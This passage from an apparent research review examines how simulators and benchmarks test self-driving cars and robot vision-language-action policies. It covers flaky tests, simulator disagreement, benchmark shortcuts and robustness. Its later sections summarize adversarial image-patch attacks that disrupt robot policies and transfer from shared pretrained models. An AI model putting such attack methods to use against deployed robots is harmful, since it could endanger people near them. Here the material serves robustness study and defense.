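Some researchers discard flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded 1% to 5% of its driving tests for this reason. This can hide real hazards, since a car that leaves its lane on half of its drives is dangerous. MultiSim's rule that a test must fail in all five runs has a similar effect. A failure that occurs in 90% of runs would meet the rule only 59% of the time, and one that occurs in half of runs would meet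 it 3% of the time.

### Failures that occur in only one simulator

Because developers can run only a few physical tests, Biagiola and colleagues prioritize failures that simulators agree on. This is reasonable for choosing what to test first on a track but risky for deciding whether a system is safe.

Suppose each of three simulators independently reveals a real hazard 70% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless scenarios. Counting only the failures that occur in all three would catch 34% of the hazards, with almost no false alarms. Each simulator added under this rule would make the system look safer, because fewer failures would count. Counting failures that occur in any of the three would catch 97% of the hazards but raise a false alarm on 27% of the harmless scenarios.

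Sorokin and colleagues also trained a program to predict disagreements, so that MultiSim could skip simulating those roads. For TCP, this raised the share of valid failures from 26% to 44%. For DAVE-2, the predicted disagreements lay between the roads that the car handled and those on which it failed. A small change in the car or the road could decide whether the car fails on these roads, so a safety team might want to test them more rather than skip them.

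A follow-up study, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, November 2026), paired a detailed simulator with a faster, simpler one for each of two driving systems. The paired simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other, but mostly because the car passed in both. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. A rule that counted only failures found in both would have kept fewer than one in ten of the scenarios that failed in at least one.

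In one set of tests, another car cut in front of the car under test. Six searches of about 600 tests each in the simpler simulator found no failures that also occurred in the detailed one. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in about 320 tests. The simpler simulator gave the driving system the exact positions of obstacles, so it could not reveal failures caused by poor sensing.

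The researchers also reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator in the detailed one. About 20% failed for one system and 16% for the other. They write that the simpler simulator missed failures more often than it produced false ones, but their precision and recall figures imply the reverse. They treat the detailed simulator as correct without checking it against a real car.

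*SimFusion* predicts where the two simulators will agree and uses the detailed one everywhere else, rather than requiring agreement. It found about twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone found in the same time. SimFusion does more testing in scenarios where agreement is doubtful, whereas MultiSim used a similar prediction to skip them.

Simulators can also agree on a wrong result when they all omit the same conditions. In the MultiSim study, all three simulators showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather. The researchers matched the scenes to make the comparison fair, but a failure caused by rain or glare could not occur in any of them.

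### Checks against a physical car

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared simulated tests with drives by a real Donkey Car, which had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. The study tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images, and the other located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them.

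| System | Course | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera | Hard | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera | New room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor | Easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor | Hard | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor | New room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator raised a false alarm in one of the six comparisons and missed a real hazard in two. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car completed the hard course in all eight attempts, so poor sensing had caused its earlier failures. When they added simulated obstacles to the real car's sensor data as it drove, the number of failures matched the fully real tests in all six comparisons.

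These results come from small numbers of runs with a toy-sized car, but they bear directly on the earlier studies because Lambertenghi and colleagues used an extended version of the Donkey simulator. Biagiola and colleagues had used Donkey in place of a real car, and it was one of the three simulators in the MultiSim study. A failure could therefore be a false alarm even if it recurs in Donkey, or real even if it doesn't.

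None of these studies tested whether failures shared by several simulators are more likely to occur on a physical car than failures found in only one. Until someone tests this, it is reasonable to investigate shared failures first, but not to dismiss a failure just because it appeared in only one simulator.

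## Robot manipulation benchmarks and the failures that policies share

The driving studies tested the same software in different simulators. Most studies of robot arms instead use one simulator and change the scenes, the instructions or the policies. These studies can't expose a fault in the simulator, but they can show what a benchmark score depends on and whether policies from different labs have the same weaknesses.

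### What a LIBERO score measures

LIBERO, the most widely reported of these benchmarks, has 40 tasks in four suites of ten. LIBERO-Spatial is the set of bowl tasks described earlier. In LIBERO-Object, the arm puts groceries such as ketchup or orange juice into a basket. In LIBERO-Goal, it performs ten different actions, such as turning on a stove or putting a wine bottle on a rack. Most tasks in LIBERO-Long have two steps, such as putting two coffee pots on the stove. The other three suites use the same kind of demonstrations, fixed starting positions and success checker as the bowl tasks.

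*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, scenery, objects and goals as its training tasks. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts that are hard to see. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the demonstrations of a task closely resemble one another and that each scene has only 2.6 tasks on average. A policy can therefore often guess the task from the picture. A high score shows that the policy can repeat a familiar task from a slightly new position, which is a narrower skill than following instructions or coping with a new scene.

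### A high score without reading the instruction

In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues published an audit testing how much scores on five benchmarks show about general ability. They first built a deliberately simple policy, which they call a probe. It has about 0.09 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for OpenVLA, a well-known open VLA. It combines a pretrained image encoder with a small network that outputs actions, and it had no large-scale training on robot data. It can't read instructions, so on LIBERO and CALVIN it receives a task number instead and learns what each number means during training.

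| Benchmark | Probe | Best reported policy |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, tasks completed out of 5 | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, plain scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0% | 97.9% |

The probe came within one percentage point of the best result on three of LIBERO's four suites, and it beat OpenVLA's published scores on all four. On the last three benchmarks in the table it was far behind. (On SimplerEnv, the researchers gave the probe a text encoder, because the training instructions there don't come from a small fixed list.)

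The LIBERO scores are slightly inflated. Jiang and colleagues saved several versions of the probe during training and reported the one that did best on the test set. LIBERO's rules allow this because the benchmark has no separate validation set. Without that selection, the probe's average falls from 97.6% to 95.1%.

This result shows only that a LIBERO score can't establish whether a policy can read instructions. The leading policies may still be able to, but the leaderboard would look the same if none of them understood a new sentence. This shared blind spot is dangerous if someone uses LIBERO scores to argue that a robot will stop or change course when told to.

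### Records that could be due to chance

Papers often claim a record when their policy scores slightly higher than the previous best. Whether such a lead could be luck depends on which attempts each policy failed, but most papers publish only averages. Jiang and colleagues worked out what can be proved from the averages alone.

Suppose policy A succeeds in 475 of 500 attempts and policy B in 485 of the same 500. A simplified version of their test statistic is

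z = lead / √(number of attempts on which the outcomes differ)

and the lead is significant at the 5% level if z is above about 1.64. If B succeeded everywhere that A did, the outcomes differ on only 10 attempts, so z is 10/√10, or 3.2. But if the two policies never failed on the same attempt, the outcomes differ on all 25 of A's failures and all 15 of B's. Then z is 10/√40, or 1.6, and the lead could be chance. The same two averages fit both cases. With 50 attempts per task, a lead of one or two successes can never be significant.

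The researchers counted a record as provably significant only if it passed the test whatever the hidden outcomes were. This was true of 19.8% of claimed records on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The last two shares are higher partly because fewer papers report results on those benchmarks, which leaves larger gaps between the scores. Many of the other records may be real improvements, but the published numbers aren't enough to establish it. The order of the top policies on LIBERO is therefore weak evidence about which is better, even on LIBERO itself.

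### New samples and new positions

As with ImageNet, a high score could come from tuning to the particular test examples or from fitting a narrow set of conditions, and Jiang and colleagues checked for both.

To test the first possibility, they generated new starting positions for LIBERO with the original program and ran three policies 10,000 times each. All three scored between 97.2% and 97.8% on the old positions and on the new ones. The largest change was 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Years of reuse seem to have done LIBERO's fixed test set little harm.

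CALVIN gave a more mixed result. In its most common test, a policy trains on three simulated tables and then works at a fourth, where it receives five instructions in a row and stops at the first failure. The score is the average number of tasks completed. During training, the colored blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same places. The researchers first drew new sequences of instructions, then used the official sequences but moved the blocks within the training range.

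| Policy | Official test | New sequences | Blocks moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 4.18 | 3.14 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 2.30 | 1.87 |

New sequences barely changed the policies' scores. Moving the blocks lowered every policy's score by 21% to 25%, although training had covered such positions. X-VLA completed all five tasks in 709 of 1,000 sequences before the blocks were moved and in 459 afterward. The order of the three policies stayed the same, so a lab that looked only at the ranking would have missed the drop.

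On SimplerEnv's task of stacking a green block on a yellow one, different changes hurt different policies. When the blocks started on small supports instead of the table, success fell from 60% to 31% for X-VLA and from 45% to 27% for Dexbotic, the two stronger policies. The two weaker ones, CogACT-Base and InternVLA-M1, changed by no more than chance could explain. Swapping the two colors in the instruction cut CogACT-Base from 21% to 10% and InternVLA-M1 from 25% to 16%, with no clear effect on the stronger two. Both kinds of scene appear in the training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, which may lead policies to act as if every block sits on the table. If so, the weakness comes from the platform, and the policies best adapted to the platform have learned that weakness most thoroughly.

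### Training data recorded beside the test

Policies tested on SimplerEnv are usually trained on data from a real WidowX arm and then tested in simulation. A high score may not show that a policy can handle this large change in visual input, because the benchmark lets labs train on any data, including data from simulation.

Jiang and colleagues exploited this deliberately. For each of the four WidowX tasks, they used a script to generate 120 demonstrations in the test simulator, with objects placed within a few millimeters of the official starting positions. They then trained a separate policy of only 22 million parameters for each task. Together, these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts. The reported result for X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and was trained broadly on real and simulated robots, was 92 of 96. The score therefore can't be used to tell whether a policy generalizes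 or was trained on near-copies of the test conditions. This problem is specific to SimplerEnv, because the training data for the other four benchmarks already cover the test conditions or come close to them.

RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 did best in the audit, and RoboTwin varies its objects and scenes much more than LIBERO does. They did well partly because the researchers moved objects or redrew samples only on LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv. The audit also didn't examine the simulated physics. In RoboTwin 2.0, objects flew out of thin-walled containers, which changed the ranking of five models.

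### Larger changes to LIBERO's scenes

Two benchmarks from 2025 changed LIBERO more drastically. In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues altered the objects, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task or the surroundings, then tested OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. Success rates above 90% on standard LIBERO could fall to 0% when objects were moved or the task changed. OpenVLA and π0 always failed once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 always failed beyond about 0.4 units. If the units are the same, 0.2 is four times the width of the square in which LIBERO's bowl normally starts.

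In individual runs, when the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual spot. When they put a can of soup there, the arm picked it up. An instruction made of random letters produced almost the same movement as the real one. In another test, a policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

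In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change to the task setup. Some changes hurt every policy, and a different starting pose for the arm lowered each one's success rate by at least 44 percentage points. The effect of other changes varied by policy. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 1.1%, but π0-fast, a version of π0, fell only from 85.5% to 66.4%. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, which succeeded 59.7% of the time after the main camera moved, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera.

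In tests of OpenVLA-OFT, pairs of changes also consistently reduced success more than they would have if their effects were independent. For example, if one change leaves a policy with 80% of its original success rate and another leaves it with 70%, independent effects would leave it with 56% when both changes are made. Tests that vary one condition at a time may therefore make a policy look safer than it would be in a room that differs in several ways.

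Rewording the instruction seemed to do little harm, but Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT largely ignored the instruction, which makes a policy look robust to any change in wording. On LIBERO-Object, it did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object.

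Jiang and colleagues fairly object that many of the changed scenes in both benchmarks lie outside the training data, so a low score may show weak generalization without showing that the policy is overfitted to LIBERO. The distinction makes little difference to a person standing next to the robot, but it helps in deciding what to fix, because more varied training might solve weak generalization.

### How far newer policies have recovered

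Policies have improved considerably on LIBERO-Plus, which now has 10,030 changed tasks. The scores in the first three rows below come from Fei and colleagues. The last two come from *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and from *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested a policy called ABot-M0. All five policies were trained on standard LIBERO without the changed scenes.

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Camera moved | Arm starts differently |
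|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 13.8% | 6.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% |
| SimpleMemVLA | 97.5% | 78.4% | 76.9% | 68.4% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% |

The last three policies score almost the same on standard LIBERO but differ by up to 10 points on LIBERO-Plus, and by much more when the arm starts in a different position. This shows a real improvement that standard LIBERO could no longer measure, although ABot-M0 still fails one in five of the changed tasks.

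Varied training also helps, but unevenly. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 runs that varied in the same ways as the test. Overall success rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with a different starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, far below SimpleMemVLA's result without such data. The early results therefore don't show a permanent limit of VLAs, since a weakness that nearly every policy had in 2025 was much smaller in some policies by late 2026.

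High scores on LIBERO are still poor predictors of scores on other benchmarks. Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 separately for each benchmark, with the same underlying language model. ABot-M0 reached 96.8% on LIBERO and 85.5% on RoboTwin 2.0, but 47.8% on a set of RoboCasa tasks with a humanoid robot. On CALVIN it completed an average of 3.6 of 5 tasks, even though its training had included the table used in the test. It succeeded at pushing blocks to the left 61% of the time but to the right only 31%, and the researchers have not established why.

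### Do policies fail in the same ways?

The largest comparison, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026), tested seven policies over 93,800 trials. It applied 22 kinds of change to the images, the instruction, the robot's sense of its own position, its commands or the scene, each at three strengths. Every policy faced the same 13,200 changed trials and 200 unchanged ones.

The policies' success rates fell from 79–97% without changes to 40–63% with them. Chen and colleagues divide each policy's success rate with a change by its rate without it, so that policies with different starting rates can be compared. The table gives this ratio for five of the changes.

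| Change | Average of seven policies | Worst policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the image covered | 33% | 23% | 44% |
| Errors in the reported gripper position | 39% | 29% | 51% |
| Commands delayed | 48% | 42% | 59% |
| Motion blur | 46% | 2% | 69% |
| Distracting text added to the instruction | 49% | 0.4% | 72% |

Occlusion, which covers part of the image, badly hurt all seven policies. On average, motion blur and distracting instructions did about as much harm as delayed commands, but their effects varied widely between policies. UniVLA succeeded in only 4% of trials with the mildest blur, while TBD-VLA stayed near 65% even with the strongest. A single distracting clause reduced OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA to less than 2% success, while the other five policies kept roughly 60% to 73% of their success rates. When the robot lost all readings of its own position, three policies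 almost stopped working and four were barely affected.

Switching to another policy could help with blur or distracting text, but would help much less with occlusion. Failures that policies share under occlusion don't necessarily come from a shared flaw, because the strongest setting covered 40% of the image and in some trials may have hidden something that any policy would need to see.

The result for distracting text also complicates the earlier claim that OpenVLA-OFT ignores language, because a policy that ignored the text could not collapse when someone adds a clause. Yet some of the reworded instructions that Fei and colleagues tested also contained irrelevant details, and the policy still succeeded in about 80% of the reworded tasks. Either the policy reacts to some kinds of text and not others, or the longer instruction caused a problem in how the test passed text to the policy. Both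 tests ran on LIBERO, so two robustness tests on the same platform can lead to opposite conclusions.

Part of the overall loss in LIBERO-MOR may come from the test set-up. Saving the camera images as high-quality JPEGs, a change that people would hardly notice, lowered the scores of at least six of the seven policies by 22 to 34 points. π0.5 fell from 97% to 74% or 75% under the mildest settings for compression, noise, brightness and shadow. Yet it scored 93% with five extra objects on the table, the strongest setting for that change. The paper does not explain this pattern. One possible cause is the limit of 220 steps per attempt, which leaves little time for LIBERO-Long's two-step tasks, but Chen and colleagues describe the same limit for the unchanged trials. A loss common to so many unrelated changes is probably a platform effect. The contrasts between policies are more trustworthy than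 the size of the average drop, because a common loss can't explain why blur makes UniVLA fail but has little effect on TBD-VLA.

### Checking whether the same trials fail

Similar average losses don't show that policies fail together. Suppose policies A and B each fail 80 of the same 200 trials. They could fail on exactly the same 80, or on 80 different ones each. A correlation between their failures separates these cases:

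φ = (p_AB − p_A·p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A)·p_B(1 − p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the shares of trials that each policy fails, both 0.4 in this example, and p_AB is the share that both fail.

| Trials that both policies fail | Correlation φ |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.67 |
| 32 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 1 |

Someone who has only the averages could not tell which row is true. The difference matters to anyone who treats several policies as separate evidence, or who hopes one can take over when another fails. By the earlier formula for the effective number of labs, seven policies with an average correlation of 0.58 would be equivalent to only about 1.6 independent ones.

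The correlation still mixes shared flaws with plain difficulty because, as explained earlier, even policies with nothing in common fail together on hard trials. If difficulty alone led to 50 joint failures in this example, an observed count of 60 would exceed expectations by 10, not by 28. A fuller calculation would have these steps:

1. Match the trials of the two policies by task, starting state, type of change and strength.
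2. Keep only those that both policies completed without the change, so that the failures reflect the change.
3. Sort the trials into groups of similar difficulty, for example by task and strength.
4. In each group, multiply the number of trials by the two failure rates to get the expected number of joint failures.
5. Add up the expected numbers and compare the total with the joint failures that occurred.

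Like the educational-testing method described earlier, step 4 will count a flaw as difficulty if every policy has it. Repeated runs are also necessary because the same policy can succeed in a trial on one machine and fail in it on another, and this random variation makes two policies look less alike than they are.

LIBERO-MOR is well suited to this calculation because all seven policies faced matching trials. Chen and colleagues report success rates for each policy and change but not how often two policies failed on the same trial. They plan to release the individual trial outcomes. Each combination of task, change and strength has only five trials, so an analyst would have to pool some combinations to get usable failure rates. If other labs also published their individual trial outcomes, analysts could settle many of the disputed records that Jiang and colleagues could not classify.

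Even a strong correlation would not show where a shared failure comes from. All seven policies ran in LIBERO's simulator with the same arm, cameras and success checker. LIBERO-PRO, LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-X also build on LIBERO, so agreement among them doesn't rule out a fault in the physics engine or the images. Testing the same changes on SimplerEnv would replace both the engine and the arm, but each policy would need new training, which could itself remove or add a weakness. If occlusion still stopped all seven policies there, the LIBERO platform would be a less likely cause. If UniVLA then coped with mild blur, researchers would have to determine whether the new images or the new training was responsible.

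## Pretrained models as a common source of weakness

A policy tested in a new simulator still contains the same pretrained model. Many labs build their policies from the same few pretrained models, so a flaw in one of these models could affect every policy built on it.

### How a VLA is assembled

Nearly all VLAs have three main parts: a vision encoder, a language model and an action head, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*. In OpenVLA, they work together as follows:

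1. The vision encoder divides the camera image into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and describes each square with a list of numbers. OpenVLA runs two encoders side by side and joins their outputs. One, DINOv2, learned from images alone, and the other, SigLIP, learned to match images with text.
2. A small network called the projector converts these lists into a form that the language model can take as input.
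3. The language model, Llama 2, combines them with the words of the instruction.
4. The action head turns the result into a movement command for the arm.

As a formula, this is

action = head(language model(projector(encoder(image)), instruction))

All of OpenVLA's camera input passes through its vision encoder. If the encoder gives the same output for two different scenes, no later part of the model can distinguish them.

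Action heads vary more between policies. OpenVLA produces actions one token at a time, as a language model produces words. π0 starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into a movement.

Robot datasets are far smaller than the web image and text datasets used to train these models. Labs therefore usually start from a vision-language model, in which an encoder and a language model already work together, and fine-tune it on robot data. According to Li and colleagues, labs typically freeze the encoder or adjust it only lightly. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) froze the whole vision-language model when fine-tuning NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, so any flaw in that model remained unchanged.

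### The parts and data that labs share

Labs choose from a fairly short list of pretrained models to build on. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) names Qwen-VL, PaliGemma, Prismatic and SmolVLM as common choices, and presents its own policy, OpenEAI-VLA. The table shows the parts and data of several open policies.

| Policy | Vision encoder | Language model | Main training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | DINOv2 and SigLIP | Llama 2 | 970,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment |
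| UniVLA | DINOv2 and SigLIP | Llama 2 | Part of Open X-Embodiment, navigation data, human video |
| π0 | SigLIP | Gemma | About 10,000 hours of the company's own data, Open X-Embodiment |
| GR00T N1.7 | Part of Cosmos-Reason2 | Part of Cosmos-Reason2, which has the Qwen3-VL design | Robot data, 20,000 hours of human video |
| OpenEAI-VLA | Part of Qwen3-VL | Part of Qwen3-VL | Open X-Embodiment |
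| SmolVLA | Part of SmolVLM | Part of SmolVLM | 22,900 episodes recorded by hobbyists and other users |

OpenVLA and UniVLA are both built on Prismatic. π0 and its successor π0.5 are built on Google's PaliGemma, which, like Prismatic, contains a SigLIP encoder. Physical Intelligence publishes both π0 and π0.5 in its *openpi* collection for anyone to fine-tune.

Open X-Embodiment pools more than a million recordings from 21 institutions, covering 22 kinds of robot. Besides the policies in the table, Octo, CogACT, SpatialVLA and MolmoAct all learned from it, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*. DROID, with about 75,000 episodes, is part of the training data for X-VLA and VLA-JEPA. If such recordings rarely show a person reaching towards the gripper, these policies will have had little chance to learn how to respond.

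The same survey adds that most industrial models train mainly on their developers' own data, and that data sources have diverged since early 2025. But a company with private robot data can start from a public model. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on Google's open Gemma 3. Companies that don't share robot data may therefore still build on the same pretrained model.

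### A direct test of inheritance

In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether robot policies inherit weaknesses from the vision-language models they are built on. They designed small image patches to disturb a vision-language model, without using any robot policy, and then placed the patches in OpenVLA's camera view on LIBERO. Each patch covered 5% of the image at a random location. They compared patches designed on three models with patches of random noise and plain grey.

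| Patch | Main parts the source model shares with OpenVLA | Success on LIBERO-Spatial | Average success on four suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.4% | 68.8% |
| Random noise | | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| Plain grey | | 62.0% | 48.2% |
| Designed on Prismatic | Encoder and language model | 39.0% | 33.2% |
| Designed on LLaVA-1.5 | Language model | 54.8% | 43.8% |
| Designed on PaliGemma | Neither, though its encoder is related | 62.0% | 48.7% |

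Patches of random noise alone lowered OpenVLA's success by about 20 points on average, probably in part because they could cover something the robot needed to see. Random noise is therefore the fair baseline. Compared with it, the Prismatic patches lowered success by a further 16 points and the LLaVA patches by 5, while the PaliGemma patches made almost no difference. The study tried three kinds of patch for each source model, and the source models ranked in the same order for all three.

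Prismatic and LLaVA both use Llama 2, so a shared language model can't explain why the Prismatic patches did about 11 points more damage than the LLaVA patches. The main difference is that LLaVA uses a different encoder, CLIP. This suggests that the weakness comes mainly from the encoder.

Shared robot data can't explain the result either, because Prismatic had not learned from robot data when Pang and colleagues designed patches on it. The weakness also doesn't depend on how LIBERO looks. Designing the patches with photographs of real robots instead of LIBERO images changed OpenVLA's average success rate by only 0.3 points. The original patches also lowered the success rate of Prismatic's other descendant, UniVLA, to 46%, compared with 68% with random noise and 93% with no patch.

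The experiment doesn't completely isolate the encoder, because OpenVLA also inherited Prismatic's projector and its version of Llama 2, which Prismatic's developers had already connected to these encoders. Although PaliGemma's encoder is also based on SigLIP, PaliGemma's patches had no clear effect, so an encoder from the same family isn't enough to produce an effect.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about images, changing only the encoder and keeping LLaVA's language model and projector. Disturbances designed on the standard CLIP encoder had almost no effect on systems with encoders hardened against such disturbances, but those designed on one hardened encoder transferred better to the others. This supports the view that the encoder matters more than the language model, and suggests that similar training can give different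 encoders a common weakness.

These disturbances are designed to find a model's weakest point. They show that OpenVLA and UniVLA share a weakness, but not that both would fail in the same ordinary scene, such as sunlight reflecting off a table. Pang and colleagues also tested moving policies only in simulation.

### Transfer between finished policies

Two other studies designed patches on OpenVLA itself and tried them on other policies, again in LIBERO. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested its patches on OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested its patches on UniVLA and CronusVLA. The table gives average success rates on the four suites.

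| Policy tested | Relationship to OpenVLA | Without a patch | With a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version for all suites | Direct descendant | 98% | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate version for each suite | Direct descendant | 97% | 44% |
| UniVLA | Same ancestor, Prismatic | 95% | 26% |
| CronusVLA | Not stated | 92% | 79% |
| π0 | Different ancestor | 92% | 86% |

The close relatives lost far more than π0 did. π0's loss of 6 points is hardly more than the 5 points that random noise cost OpenVLA in the same study, and Lu and colleagues report no random-patch result for π0. So there is little evidence that OpenVLA's weakness carried over to π0. CronusVLA lost 11 points more under attack than with random noise, but this result is harder to interpret because Fu and colleagues don't say which pretrained model CronusVLA comes from. It also uses several camera frames at a time, which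 could account for the weak transfer.

The sizes of the losses aren't comparable between studies. Random noise left UniVLA at 93% in Fu and colleagues' tests but at 68% in Pang and colleagues' tests, although the patches covered the same share of the image. The studies used different versions of UniVLA, and the patches may have hidden different things, because Lu and colleagues chose positions that kept the objects visible while Pang and colleagues chose positions at random.

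OpenVLA and its relatives also share more than ancestry. UniVLA learned from some of the same robot recordings, and every policy in the table ran in the same simulator after fine-tuning on LIBERO tasks. Unlike the patches designed on Prismatic, those designed on OpenVLA could exploit something that both policies learned from robot data.

Some research on defenses already treats inherited weaknesses as a realistic threat. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) assumes that an attacker can study a public policy and then disturb versions that other labs have fine-tuned for new tasks. Pang and colleagues suggest keeping one set of test patches for each ancestor and using it to check all the policies descended from that ancestor, but they haven't tested this as a defense.

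### Descendants that don't share a weakness

Models built from the same pretrained model don't necessarily share its weaknesses. Pang and colleagues also tested π0.5 with patches designed on PaliGemma, the pretrained model it was built from. π0.5 succeeded 93.6% of the time with these patches, 94.6% with random noise and 96.6% with no patch.

The paper offers two explanations. Physical Intelligence changed a large share of PaliGemma's parameters when it trained π0.5, which may have removed the weakness. The action head also refines each movement over several steps, which may smooth out the disturbance. The experiment didn't test these explanations separately, and they have different implications. If retraining removes the weakness, a lab that freezes the encoder to save computing time will keep it. If the action head is responsible, the weakness may still be in the encoder and could reappear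 in a policy with a different head.

Ancestry alone doesn't easily explain one result from the same tests. Patches designed on OpenVLA with an earlier method lowered π0.5's success rate to between 83% and 88%, a larger drop than any patch designed on its own ancestor, PaliGemma, caused. The methods differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. But OpenVLA, unlike PaliGemma, had learned to control robots, so π0.5 and OpenVLA may share some weaknesses that both acquired from robot training.

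Fine-tuning can also give models with the same pretrained base different weaknesses. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA are both built on Prismatic, but in the LIBERO-MOR tests described earlier, a distracting clause in the instruction kept OpenVLA-OFT from completing its tasks and did not stop UniVLA. Motion blur hurt UniVLA more than any other policy tested. Neither weakness can come from Prismatic alone. In Fu and colleagues' tests, one version of UniVLA had no successes on LIBERO-Object under the same patch that left another version with a 75% success rate on LIBERO-Goal. Both the fine-tuning and the tasks differed, so either could explain the gap.

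*FailureSpot* (2026), which develops a way to detect failures as they happen, observes that different VLAs tend to fail in different ways. For example, one may repeat a useless grasp, while another keeps making large movements without getting closer to the goal.

### Unrelated policies that fail alike

Policies can also fail in the same way because the task is hard. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compared several policies on a low-cost real arm. Repeated movements and unstable grasps were common in all of them, while recovery from mistakes varied greatly with the policy's design. Holding an object with a cheap gripper is difficult for any policy, so the unstable grasps are weak evidence that the policies share a pretrained model. The differences in recovery are more informative about the policies themselves.

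Fu and colleagues suggest another reason for common weaknesses. They argue that a VLA has to find the robot's arm in the camera image before it can plan a movement, and that their patches transfer because they disrupt this step. If so, two policies that don't share a pretrained model could still share a weakness because both had to learn the same skill. The weak transfer to CronusVLA suggests this isn't the whole explanation.

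*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested three driving models on a highway and found almost identical overall vulnerability scores, between 0.828 and 0.835. This similarity alone doesn't show that a shared component made the models vulnerable, since the situation could be hard for any model or the scores could match by coincidence. Among the language models discussed earlier, shared ancestry explained only part of the agreement.

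### Separating ancestry from data and simulator

To find the source of a common weakness, a study would have to vary the pretrained model, the robot data and the simulator independently. It could train two pretrained models, such as Prismatic and PaliGemma, on each of two non-overlapping sets of robot recordings, which would give four policies. All four should have the same type of action head and the same training procedure, and the researchers would test each policy in two simulators with different physics engines and rendering.

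They would then count how often each pair of policies fails on the same trials, beyond what the difficulty of the trials predicts. The pattern would suggest a source:

| Pairs with more joint failures than expected | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Same ancestor, different robot data | The ancestor |
| Different ancestors, same robot data | The robot data |
| Different in both, but only in one simulator | That simulator |
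| Different in both, in both simulators | The task, or a flaw common to both ancestors |

If all four policies are fine-tuned on LIBERO's 50 demonstrations per task, they share data again, even if their earlier training used different recordings. Each set of robot recordings would therefore need its own demonstrations of the test tasks. Each policy would also need several training runs, as in comparisons between physics engines.

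Researchers can already vary the pretrained model alone. *VLM4VLA* (2026) attaches the same small action head to many vision-language models and fine-tunes all the parameters of each. A similar set-up could test the explanations for π0.5's resistance by comparing a frozen encoder with a trained one, and then changing only the action head.

Once Chen and colleagues release the trial outcomes they plan to share from LIBERO-MOR, analysts could check whether OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA fail on the same trials more often than less closely related policies do. This could give an early indication without any new training, but a high correlation would not separate the effect of the two models' ancestry from that of the robot data and simulator they also share.

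## Standard robots and experiments repeated in other labs

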